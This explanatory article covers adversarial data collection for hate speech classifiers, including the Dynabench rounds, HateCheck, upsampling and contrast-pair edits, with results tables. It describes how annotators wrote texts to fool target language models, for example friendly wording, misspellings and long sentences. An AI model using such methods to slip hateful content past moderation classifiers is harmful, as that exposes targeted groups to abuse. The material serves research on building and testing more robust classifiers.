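# Human-written adversarial examples for training hate speech classifiers

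## Why would a hate speech classifier need examples that nobody posted?

A hate speech classifier is a model that reads a text and labels it hateful or not hateful. Social media companies use such classifiers to pick out posts for human moderators, and sometimes to remove posts automatically. Social scientists use them to estimate how much hate a site carries and whom it targets. Most of these classifiers learn from real posts labelled by hand. Some projects instead train them on texts that nobody posted. Annotators write new hateful and harmless examples and see which ones the current classifier gets wrong, and the team then retrains the classifier on the results. They do this mostly because of how researchers collect real posts.

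Researchers usually start with a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned the general patterns of a language from large amounts of ordinary text, and train it on thousands of posts labelled as hateful or not. The model gives each post a score for "hateful", and when the score and label disagree, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to move the score towards the label. Nobody gives the model a rule for what counts as hate, so it learns to rely on whatever features separate the hateful posts from the rest, even a word like "football" if it happens to separate them.

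### What counts as hate speech

Hate speech has no agreed definition. A common one comes from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being part of that group. Protected groups share a characteristic such as race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation, roughly the list in equality law. On this definition, calling a stranger an idiot is abuse of an individual, but calling someone an idiot because of their religion is hate speech. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) calls these person-directed and group-directed abuse. Many datasets add a middle label, "offensive", for swearing and insults unrelated to a group.

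Researchers disagree more about which groups count. Some definitions cover every group defined by race, religion, gender and so on, including majorities, while others cover only marginalised groups. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) excludes men, white people and heterosexuals from its definition. The definition in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) is also limited to marginalised groups, but adds poor people. Annotators for that paper's German dataset were unsure whether American or French migrants in Germany belonged to a protected group, and the researchers decided that they did not.

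A contemptuous sentence about white men may therefore be labelled hateful in one dataset and harmless in another, and a classifier trained on both learns from contradictory labels. It isn't always possible to tell which rule a dataset followed. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that 23 reported no definition.

A written definition also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) trained models on six well-known datasets and checked whether each model followed its dataset's definition. One of the datasets was the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments. It explicitly covers dominant groups as well as minorities, but models trained on it missed much of the hate against both.

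Newer models can take a definition in their instructions instead of being trained on labelled posts, but this may not solve the problem. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested seven such models on four datasets. Supplying a dataset's definition significantly improved agreement with its labels in 8 of 28 comparisons and significantly worsened it in another 8.

### How researchers find hateful posts

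Hate speech is a small share of what people post. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful on average across eight languages. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, estimated 0.7% using a broader definition that included attacks on political groups. Its random sample of 20,000 Kenyan tweets contained 31 hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a team would have to label about 1.7 million random tweets to find 5,000 hateful ones.

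Researchers often draw up a list of words likely to accompany hate, then collect and label posts that contain them. Keyword search is the most common method in the survey by Wang and colleagues, used in 73 of the 135 datasets. It raises the share of abusive content. In the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, an average of 36.7% of the content was abusive, compared with a likely figure of under 1% on the sites themselves.

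The choice of keywords shapes a dataset collected by keyword search. A search for slurs, for example, misses hateful posts that contain none. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, found that the hateful tweets it collected with 89 hate-related keywords were less varied than those in a random sample. Searching by topic can also tie ordinary words to the abusive label. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer showed this in *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), using the field's most widely used dataset at the time. Its creators had searched for terms likely to occur alongside abuse and collected a great many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so words such as "football", "sport" and "commentator" appeared almost only in tweets labelled abusive.

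Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers checked by hand, they found that at most 5% were. The dataset also drew 99% of its racist tweets from one account and more than 70% of its sexist tweets from two, so a classifier could do well by recognising three people's style and favourite subjects.

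### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless text that it labels hateful, and a false negative is a hateful text that it labels harmless. Take an invented test of 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful:

| | Classifier's label: hateful | Classifier's label: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 60 | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 60 (false positives) | 840 | 900 |

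Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 60 out of 120, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged: 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two into one number that is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

The same calculation for the harmless class gives a precision of 840/880, a recall of 840/900 and an F1 of about 0.94. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.74 here, so the rarer class counts as much as the more common one. Accuracy would hide the problem, because this classifier labels 900 of the 1,000 posts correctly, or 90%, and so would a program that labelled every post harmless, even though its macro F1 would be 0.47.

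Precision also depends heavily on the share of test posts that are hateful. Suppose the invented classifier kept the same error rates on 100,000 posts, of which 0.29% were hateful. It would catch 174 of the 290 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 6,650 harmless ones, so its precision would drop from 50% to under 3%.

Researchers normally test a classifier on posts held back from its dataset, but these share the quirks of the posts used for training. Classifiers tend to score lower on out-of-domain tests, which use texts from another source or collected by another method. A classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on the football-biased dataset scored a macro F1 of about 80 out of 100 on that dataset's held-out posts, and between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. The datasets also differed in website and labelling habits, so the search terms may not account for the whole drop.

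### HateCheck

A single score gives little idea of what a classifier gets wrong. HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, borrows a method from software engineering in which testers give a program inputs chosen to exercise one function at a time and look only at the output. The team drew 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They kept those they could test with a single English text whose correct label was not in dispute. They excluded humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

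That left 29 functional tests. Eighteen contain hateful texts, each covering one form of expression, such as threats, slurs or hate phrased as a question. The other eleven contain harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love [group]" compared with "I hate [group]". The researchers made most cases by inserting the names of seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) into templates, so each group has the same number of these cases. Ten trained annotators checked the 3,901 texts, with five checking each one. For 22 texts, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The team removed those and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful.

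In December 2020 and January 2021 the researchers ran HateCheck on several classifiers. Two were BERT models, one trained on 24,783 tweets from a keyword-heavy dataset (Davidson) and one on 99,996 tweets from a dataset closer to a random sample (Founta). Another was Perspective, a commercial service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The table gives the percentage of cases each classifier labelled correctly on some of the tests.

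| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless texts* | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Negated hate ("no [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Condemning hate while quoting it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| *Hateful texts* | | | |
| Implicit derogation | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Altered spelling (range of five tests) | 43.9–69.9 | 37.6–58.6 | 68.2–88.7 |

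The false positives are consistent with a model that reacts to words and ignores how they are used. This is clearest with identity terms. In one dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" occurred in abusive posts, so for a model trained on that data, the word itself predicts abuse. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, also trigger false positives, as do replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. These errors penalise the people whom hate speech targets and those who defend them.

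False negatives come from gaps in the training data. Implicit hate conveys contempt through stereotypes, comparisons or sarcasm, without abusive words, and Wiegand argues in *Implicitly abusive language* that existing datasets make it hard to learn. Altered spellings of familiar words may rarely or never appear in the data, and some groups are barely mentioned. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets labelled 35% of the template cases about women correctly, against 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups, although the sentences were identical apart from the group's name. The one trained on the Founta tweets did worst on disabled people, at 37%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such differences largely to the training data, since the two models share an architecture.

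Those models are old now, but ordinary training data still produces the same kind of failure. In October 2026, Paschalides and colleagues trained a compact relative of BERT on the Measuring Hate Speech comments. It scored at least 0.80 in macro F1 on held-out comments from that corpus, but 0.27 on HateCheck. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck without further training on labelled posts.

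A score like that shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses, as Röttger and colleagues say of their own suite. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation. The suite covers seven groups, avoids the slang of particular communities and does not change as language does. It has also been public for years, so recent models may have been trained on its cases. On two datasets of real posts in the same study, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.682 and 0.776. Disputable labels in those datasets may explain some of the gap, but it is far too wide for HateCheck to replace a test on real posts. A later version, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), extends the suite to ten languages and drops the tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

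### Writing the missing examples

A classifier that fails on replies condemning hate can be trained on more of them. Keyword search is a poor way to find these replies because the same keywords also retrieve the hate they quote, but a person can write one in under a minute. Röttger and colleagues suggest writing training examples for whichever tests a model fails, but warn that these additions may introduce their own biases.

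Synthetic data are texts that people write for a dataset rather than collect from real users' posts. (HateCheck is an example, though its purpose is testing.) Vidgen and Derczynski grant that such texts may not represent how abuse appears on real sites, but argue that they can cover a wider range of abuse and that researchers can share them more easily. Tweets are hard to share because many teams publish only the tweets' identification numbers, and the tweets themselves disappear. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months.

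In adversarial collection, people write texts that a given model, called the target model, labels wrongly. Standard collection also has people write or label texts, but without trying to fool a model. For either method, a project can use anonymous crowdworkers, who are paid per task, or trained annotators, whom it recruits and teaches.

The literature often calls trained annotators "experts", but Vidgen and Derczynski found the word applied to people as different as undergraduates with modest training and researchers with doctorates in the study of prejudice. In Goldzycher and colleagues' German project, the annotators were students or university staff trained in the team's guidelines, and the paper's authors served as the "expert annotators" who settled their disagreements.

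## How does a team write examples against a model, round by round?

Adversarial collection alternates between writing and training, in a loop of five steps:

1. The team trains the first target model on the labelled texts it already has.
2. An annotator writes a text, states whether it is hateful and submits it. The target model returns its own label almost at once, so the annotator can see whether the text fooled it and change the next attempt accordingly.
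3. Other annotators read the text and say whether the writer's label is right. An expert settles the disputes.
4. The team sets some of the new texts aside for testing, adds the rest to the training data and trains the classifier again.
5. The retrained classifier becomes the next target model, and the annotators go back to step 2.

Suppose an annotator suspects that the model takes the word "love" as a sign that a text is harmless. They write "I love it when [group] leave the room", mark it as hateful and submit it. If the model labels it harmless, they have found a weakness and can test whether another friendly word or a longer sentence also fools the model. If the model labels it hateful, they try something else. The dataset keeps the entry either way and records whether it fooled the model.

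The check in step 3 matters more here than in standard collection. If a writer labels a harmless text as hateful and the model correctly calls it harmless, the software records a successful attack. Writers' labeling mistakes are therefore concentrated among the entries that look most valuable, and a classifier trained on them would learn the wrong labels.

Teams usually track progress with the model error rate, the share of annotators' entries that the target model labels wrongly. If annotators submit 200 texts and the model mislabels 90 of them, the rate is 45%. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would err on ordinary posts, because the annotators are trying to fool it. The rate also depends as much on the annotators as on the model, and it can rise simply because they have become better at fooling the model.

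Emily Dinan and colleagues used crowdworkers to run an earlier version of the loop in 2019, for offensive language in general. Vidgen and colleagues were the first to build a hate speech dataset this way. They used trained annotators and ran four rounds between September 2020 and January 2021.

### Dynabench

The annotators worked on Dynabench, an open-source website that Facebook's AI researchers built with several universities. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the site runs a model in the background and shows the user the model's predicted probabilities for each text. An "inspect model" option estimates how much each word or word fragment contributed to the prediction. If the name of a group accounts for most of a "hateful" score, an annotator can use that to decide what to try next. The site also prompts users to explain why their label is correct and why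 the model was, or might have been, fooled. Research teams can bring their own annotators, take volunteers or connect the site to Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowdwork.

Dynabench launched with four tasks: hate speech detection, sentiment analysis, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kiela and colleagues chose an adversarial design because they cared more about a model's worst-case performance than its average performance, at least for systems that interact with people in the real world.

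They also expected that texts invented for a website would differ from what people write on social media, and that the effort to fool a model might make them stranger still. Annotators might all target the same weakness, and the retrained model could then fix it but forget something it had learned two rounds before. The paper's remedy is to test every model on all the rounds, not only the latest. The texts might also exploit the quirks of one target model and be of little use for training others. Kiela and colleagues suggest having annotators write against several different models at once, but the hate speech project used a single architecture, RoBERTa, throughout.

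Setting up a new task on Dynabench originally took a fair amount of engineering. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short configuration file, from which the system generates the web pages and hosts the model. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, later took on the platform's development. By then Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples across all its tasks. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page lists plans for three new tasks a year and the need for sustainable research funding.

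### The starting model

To give annotators a first model to attack, Vidgen and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model with about 125 million parameters on 11 existing English datasets, which together held 468,928 texts. In the original datasets, 22% of these texts were labelled hateful or toxic. "Toxic" includes much that is merely rude, so the combined data mixed several definitions, most of them broader than the one the project gave its annotators.

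This model labelled 60% of HateCheck's cases correctly. The two BERT models that Röttger and colleagues tested, each trained on a single dataset, scored 63.2% and 60.2%. Labelling every case hateful would have scored higher than all three models, because 69% of the cases are hateful. Pooling nearly half a million ordinary texts had not fixed the weaknesses that HateCheck tests for.

### Four rounds of writing

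Each round produced roughly 10,000 entries. In round 1 the annotators received no advice on how to fool the model. They invented texts, looked at how it responded and built on the ones that fooled it. One other annotator checked each entry, and experts reviewed the 1,011 that a checker had marked as incorrect. The team dropped 385 of these and kept the rest, correcting them where needed. About two-thirds of the remaining entries were hateful.

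Annotators who invented text freely sometimes produced duplicates. According to the notes released with Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues' *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (2021), all the duplicates came from round 1. Some annotators had entered the same text more than once, and some had written the same text as a colleague. A later release omits the duplicates.

Round 1 also recorded only whether a text was hateful. From round 2 onwards, annotators gave each hateful text one of five types:

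- Derogation openly attacks, demeans or insults a group.
- Animosity expresses abuse in an implicit or subtle way.
- Threatening language states an intention to harm a group, or supports or encourages harm.
- Support for hateful entities glorifies or justifies hateful people, organisations, events or ideas.
- Dehumanisation describes people as less than human, for instance as vermin or germs.

Annotators also named the group under attack. The team gave them a list of 29 groups to focus on and five combinations, such as Muslim women, but they could write about others. These finer labels let the team see what kinds of hate a model missed and what the dataset still lacked. The types remained uneven, though. About two-thirds of the hateful entries from the later rounds were derogation, and only about 1% expressed support for hateful entities.

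In round 2 the team gave annotators starting points instead of relying on invention alone. It used earlier research on classifiers' errors to draw up 10 categories of hateful text and 12 of harmless text, which the team called "pivots", and assigned some to each annotator. The hateful categories included rhetorical questions, long and convoluted sentences, rare insults and hostility expressed in friendly words. The harmless ones included swearing, insults aimed at an individual, complaints about objects or institutions, and replies that challenge hate. Annotators could still write something else if they had a better idea.

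The paper's first preprint gives error rates for the most common categories. It divides the data into rounds differently from the published version, so these rates show which categories were hard but do not describe the final dataset. The model missed 75% of long hateful texts, 58% of hateful texts in positive language, and only 20% of hateful texts with misspellings. It wrongly flagged 70% of replies that challenged hate on another group's behalf and 68% of neutral or positive discussions of a group. Annotators also entered texts with no deliberate trick. The model misclassified 5% of the harmless ones and 66% of the hateful ones.

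For each original entry in rounds 2 to 4, the annotators also wrote a minimally edited version, usually with the opposite label. They wrote these edits without live feedback from the model. These contrast pairs make up nearly all of the entries in those rounds.

Checking also became more elaborate in round 2. Three to five annotators looked at each original entry that had fooled the model. They could accept it, reject its label, or flag it as unrealistic or as having the wrong type or target. If two of them objected, an expert reviewed the entry. One annotator checked each edited version. According to the preprint, nobody checked original entries that had failed to fool the model. This saved labour, but if a writer and the model both gave a text the same wrong label, it would have gone straight into the dataset.

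The team measured agreement between checkers with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.815 in round 2. If half the texts are hateful, that corresponds to disagreement on about 9% of texts, compared with 50% for two people labelling at random.

The round 2 texts were easy to agree on partly because many were short and artificial. Some annotators had forced a category into an unnatural sentence, and others had reused one sentence, changing only the group. For round 3 the team banned such templates, dropped the categories and asked annotators to look for real hateful content online. Annotators had to make at least one substantial change to each text before entering it. The average entry grew from 73 characters to 205. Animosity made up about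 a quarter of the hateful entries, a larger share than before. Agreement fell to 0.55, and the team lowered the threshold for sending a disputed text to an expert.

In round 4, annotators again searched for real content, but each was assigned a particular group, such as women, Muslims or Jewish people. They visited forums where people attacked that group and looked for the subtlest hate, as well as for harmless discussions of the group that a model might flag. Agreement was 0.52, which would mean two checkers disagreed on about 24% of texts, again assuming an even split. The agreement scores for each round cover its harder entries, because the multiple checks went to entries that had fooled the model.

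The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

### Making 8,000 texts count among half a million

After each round, the team added about 80% of the new texts to the training data. In round 2 this was roughly 8,000 texts, compared with 468,928 in the starting data. If every text appeared once per pass through the data, the new texts would account for less than 2% of the adjustments to the model, and the old data would largely outweigh them.

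The team therefore used upsampling, repeating some texts in the training data to give them more weight. After rounds 1 and 2, it tried repeating the newest texts 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 times, and kept the number that gave the best score on a tenth of the new entries, which it had set aside for tuning. The best number was 5 for round 1 and 100 for round 2.

One hundred copies of 8,000 texts make 800,000, far more than the starting data:

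| Part of the third target model's training data | Texts | Copies | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 468,928 | 1 | 468,928 | 36% |
| Round 1 | about 8,900 | 5 | about 44,500 | 3% |
| Round 2 | about 8,000 | 100 | about 800,000 | 61% |

Training ran for three passes, so the model processed each round 2 text about 300 times. That much repetition may make a model memorize those texts instead of learning general patterns in hate speech.

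For the fourth target model, the team extended the list to 200 copies, but this time a single copy scored best. Round 3's 7,960 training texts therefore made up only about 0.6% of the model's training data. The mixture was nearly the same as the third model's, and round 2 still supplied three-fifths of it.

### Did the models become harder to fool?

The model error rate halved over the project, from 54.7% to 27.7%:

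| Round | Target model's training data | All entries | Hateful entries | Harmless entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting data | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | Starting data, round 1 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | Starting data, rounds 1–2 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | Starting data, rounds 1–3 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's running text swaps the last two columns. The assignment here follows the headings of its table, and it is the only one that gives the right overall rate for round 1, where hateful entries outnumbered harmless ones by almost two to one.)

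At first the annotators fooled the model more easily with harmless texts than with hateful ones, as one would expect of a classifier that reacts to swearing and the names of groups. This had reversed by round 3, when the target model had trained on thousands of harmless texts from round 2, many of them written to look hateful, and wrongly flagged far fewer new ones.

Vidgen and colleagues argue that the falling rate understates the improvement, because the annotators spent months learning what fools a classifier and so tested the later models more skillfully. That is plausible, but the task also changed in ways that could make the rate overstate the improvement. In round 1, annotators wrote every entry while watching the model's responses. In the later rounds, half the entries were edits written without any feedback, so the writers couldn't keep adjusting them until they fooled the model.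 The rates count both kinds of entry, so some of the 20-point drop between rounds 1 and 2 may not be due to retraining.

From round 2 to round 4, the mixture of originals and edits stayed the same, and the rate at which annotators fooled the model fell by less than 7 points. The instructions still differed between those rounds, and annotators who have to stay close to real posts have less freedom to exploit a model's quirks. To measure the models' improvement separately, the team would have had to ask the same annotators to attack the first and last models in the same week, under the same rules.

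### Scores on the same texts

Running all the models on one fixed set of texts is more informative. The table below gives macro F1 out of 100 on each round's development set, the tenth of the entries that the team held out from training and used for tuning. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target models* | | | | |
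| 1: starting data | 41.4 | 61.1 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| 2: adds round 1 | 95.4 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 63.2 |
| 3: adds round 2 | 94.6 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| 4: adds round 3 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 77.5 | 76.4 |
| *Comparison models, no repeated texts* | | | | |
| Round 2 only | 81.3 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 74.3 |
| Round 4 only | 78.1 | 80.2 | 75.6 | 72.5 |
| Starting data, rounds 1–2 | 93.1 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Starting data, rounds 1–3 | 93.4 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
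| Starting data, rounds 1–4 | 92.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

Each target model had trained only on earlier rounds, so its score on its own round measures how well it handles new adversarial writing. The scores for the four rounds are 41.4, 68.9, 76.8 and 76.4. The first is worse than guessing because annotators had picked out that model's mistakes. Scores rise substantially up to round 3 and then stop improving, although the texts also became harder.

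The round 4 column shows how each model scores on the same texts. Scores rise from 55.5 for the first target model to 76.4 for the fourth, even though annotators wrote these texts to fool the fourth. This is the project's best evidence that the loop improved the classifier and not only the annotators. Just over half of the rise, 11 of 21 points, came when the round 2 texts were added to the training data. But largely the same small team wrote the training and test texts, under one set of guidelines, so the models may have partly learned how these people write.

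The forgetting that Kiela and colleagues worried about did not happen. The fourth target model still scored 94.9 on round 1, whereas a model trained on round 4 alone scored 78.1. Keeping the old rounds in the training data seems to have been enough to prevent it. The round 1 scores may be somewhat inflated, though, because the paper used the version of the dataset with duplicates, and a text that appears in both the training and development data is easy to classify correctly.

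The starting data mattered little for this kind of text. A classifier trained only on round 2's 8,000 texts scored 74.3 on round 4, about the same as the third target model, which was also trained on the 468,928 starting texts and round 1. Upsampling helped moderately. Without it, a model trained on the third target model's data scored about 2 to 3 points lower on rounds 2 to 4.

Adding round 4's own training texts did not improve the score on round 4, which was 75.9 without them and 75.7 with them. That difference is well within the variation between training runs, and there was no sign of a gain on the test set either. A model trained only on round 4 did worse on that round than one trained only on round 2. One possible reason is that the 8,000 texts are subtle and each annotator's texts concern a different group, which leaves few patterns that a model of this size can learn. Another is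 that the labels limit the score, because a classifier can't be expected to match the official label every time if trained annotators often disagree about a text.

### From 60% to 95% on HateCheck

On HateCheck, a test set that the project's annotators did not write, the first target model labelled 60% of cases correctly and the fourth 95%. Perspective, the best of the systems that Röttger and colleagues had tested, reached 76.6%. Only 21 of HateCheck's 3,728 texts also appear in the new dataset, too few to explain the 35-point gain.

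HateCheck is less independent of the project than it looks, however. Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both, in the same months, and both teams took their lists of weaknesses from much the same research. Many of the categories that guided round 2 closely match HateCheck's tests:

| Category in round 2 | Closest test in HateCheck |
|---|---|
| *Hateful texts* | |
| Rhetorical questions | Hate phrased as a question |
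| Altered characters | Altered characters |
| Added spaces | Added spaces |
| *Harmless texts* | |
| Challenging hate, by a member of the group or someone else | Condemning hate, by quoting it or referring to it |
| Denying that a group has some trait | Negated hate |
| Words that can also refer to a group | Harmless words that look like slurs |
| Swearing | Swearing |
| Complaints about objects | Abuse aimed at objects |
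| Insults to an individual, direct or indirect | Abuse aimed at individuals |

By this rough matching, eight of the 12 harmless categories and three of the 10 hateful ones have a counterpart in HateCheck. (Two rows of the table each combine two harmless categories.) The contrast pairs also resemble HateCheck, since every harmless case in HateCheck is a small change to a hateful one. Round 2 dominated the training data of the last two target models because its examples were repeated a hundredfold.

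The 95% is still a real achievement. Classifiers of the time routinely flagged people who were condemning hate, and the project showed that a few thousand texts written for the purpose could largely fix that kind of error, which half a million ordinary texts had not fixed. But the score mostly measures performance on weaknesses that researchers had already listed. It also can't show how much the live feedback contributed, because the project introduced both the list of categories and the contrast pairs in round 2 and had no comparison group of annotators who wrote from the same list without a model to fool.

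A later test by outsiders was much less favourable. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested the four target models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and averaged each model's macro F1 over the six years. The first target model, trained without adversarial texts, scored 0.598, and the next three scored 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. The fourth was slightly better than the first at recognising hateful posts but worse on harmless ones.

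Di Bonaventura and colleagues also took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined word or phrase of the same meaning, which should leave the label unchanged. The first target model changed its answer in 3.5% of cases and the later ones in 5.0% to 6.5%. On these sentences, too, the first model had the highest macro F1 of the four. The researchers were studying how language changes over time, not adversarial collection, and they used only one collection of posts for the yearly scores. Still, scores on those posts showed no gain comparable to the 21-point gain on round 4's texts.

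## What do near-identical texts with opposite labels teach a model?

Most of the entries in the last three rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' project belong to contrast pairs, in which a small edit reverses the correct label. Here is an invented pair:

- "Immigrants are bad neighbours." (hateful)
- "Immigrants are good neighbours." (not hateful)

A classifier that relies on the word "immigrants" gives both sentences similar scores, so it mislabels one. Testing on held-out posts may never reveal this weakness, because they share the quirks of the training data.

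Training on the pair weakens the shortcut. A very simple classifier might give every word a weight, add up the weights in a sentence and convert the sum into a probability of hate. If it has learned a high weight for "immigrants", it might give both sentences a probability of 0.9. In training, each sentence shifts the weights of its words in proportion to the gap between the correct answer (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless) and the model's probability. The hateful sentence raises the weight of "immigrants" by 0.1 units and the harmless one lowers it by 0.9, so the weight falls until the two changes cancel. "Bad" occurs only in the hateful sentence and "good" only in the harmless one, so their weights keep moving apart and come to determine the label. BERT has no single weight per word, but the same pressure applies, because whatever the two texts share can't help to tell them apart.

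The model learns to rely on whatever the annotator changed. If the annotator had written "Drummers are bad neighbours" instead, that sentence would also be harmless, since drummers are not a protected group. But "immigrants" would then be the only word that distinguishes the hateful sentence from the harmless one, so training would raise its weight and strengthen the shortcut.

### How annotators write the edits

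The idea has two names. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used "counterfactually augmented data" for training data to which people have added such edits. The edit is "counterfactual" because it shows what the text might have looked like if its label had been different. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed similar edits for testing. A decision boundary is the dividing line between texts with one label and texts with the other. Around a given text x, Gardner and colleagues define the correct local boundary as all the texts within a small distance ε, with their correct labels:

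{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is a sample of these neighbours, and a model passes only if it labels every one correctly. Nobody has a good formula for the distance d between two sentences, so the researchers let experts judge what counts as a small change. They wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them about hate speech, and found that one person could produce 1,000 examples in about a week. Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original test sets.

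Vidgen and colleagues list four common ways of changing a label. Applied to the invented sentence "[Group] are ruining this town", they give:

| Edit | Harmless version |
|---|---|
| Change the target | "Potholes are ruining this town." |
| Reverse the sentiment | "[Group] are brightening up this town." |
| Negate the claim | "[Group] are not ruining this town." |
| Quote and condemn | "He said [group] are ruining this town. What a bigot." |

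Annotators also edited harmless texts to make them hateful. Their instructions were to keep the text realistic, make sure it clearly fit the new label, vary the edits and change as little as possible. The last two aims conflict because the smallest change is often the same one, such as adding "not".

The mix of edits varies a lot between datasets. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) used word lists to classify the edits in two of them. In Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech pairs, 55% of edits changed a positive or negative word, 23% an identity term or slur, 21% a gender word and 16% a negation, with some edits counted in more than one category. In a set of edited sexist texts, 79% of edits changed a gender word. The word lists classified 89 of 100 hand-checked pairs correctly.

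Annotators often write edits without seeing how a model responds. Gardner and colleagues recommend this because feedback would steer the edits towards the quirks of one model, and the edits are meant to mark the correct boundary for any model. They accept trying a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena are worth the effort. Without feedback, annotators may spend time on edits that the current model already handles.

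### Turning sexist texts into harmless ones

The edited sexist texts came from *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020). The team began with tweets from older datasets, new tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but", and statements from psychological questionnaires that measure sexism. Crowdworkers then relabelled a sample from each source using a single definition of sexism. Of 678 tweets labelled "hostile sexism" in an older dataset, only 278 counted as sexist under that definition.

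Other crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk then received the sexist texts, with a note on why each was labeled sexist. They earned 20 cents per edit for removing the sexism with as few changes as possible while keeping the sentence coherent. A claim that women are usually less intelligent than men could become a claim that they are equally intelligent, or that they are usually shorter. The workers produced about 2,200 edits of 1,303 texts. The team discarded the 2.3% of edits that annotators still judged sexist.

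The researchers trained logistic regression (a simple model with one weight per word), a small neural network and BERT, each with and without edits. To keep the amount of data constant, they replaced half of the non-sexist training texts with edits. They also made two versions of each test set of tweets, one with ordinary non-sexist tweets and one with edits in place of all of them.

Logistic regression trained without edits scored a macro F1 of around 90 out of 100 on the ordinary version of one test set and below 70 on the edited version. Models trained with edits showed no such drop. This is good evidence that the old training data left a weakness, but the edits in training and testing came from the same pool of workers, who had the same instructions. The models trained with edits also did slightly better on ordinary tweets, though within the margin of error. On the questionnaire statements,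 BERT trained on all the sources scored 60 without edits and 63 with them.

When trained without edits, the logistic regression model treated the first name of a television host as one of the strongest signs that a tweet was not sexist, because the data contained many rude but non-sexist attacks on her. With edits, her name dropped out of the top five, and more general words such as "person" entered. But the model also relied more on gender words as signs of sexism. The weight of "girl" rose from 2.94 to 3.28 and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80, and "women" entered the top five at 3.19. Samory and colleagues regard the new list as an improvement. It is also what one would expect from the example of the drummers, since most edits changed a gender word and every edit turned a sexist text into a harmless one.

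### Fewer misses, more false positives

In 2021, Sen and colleagues extended the test to hate speech, using Vidgen and colleagues' pairs. They trained one BERT model on original texts only and another on a set of the same size in which edited texts replaced half of the originals. They tested only on unedited texts. Including edited texts in training lowered macro F1 from 0.98 to 0.93 on held-out texts from the training source, but raised it from 0.63 to 0.66 on 3,000 tweets from another dataset, which covers hate against immigrants and women. For sexism, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on the training source and rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on another dataset.

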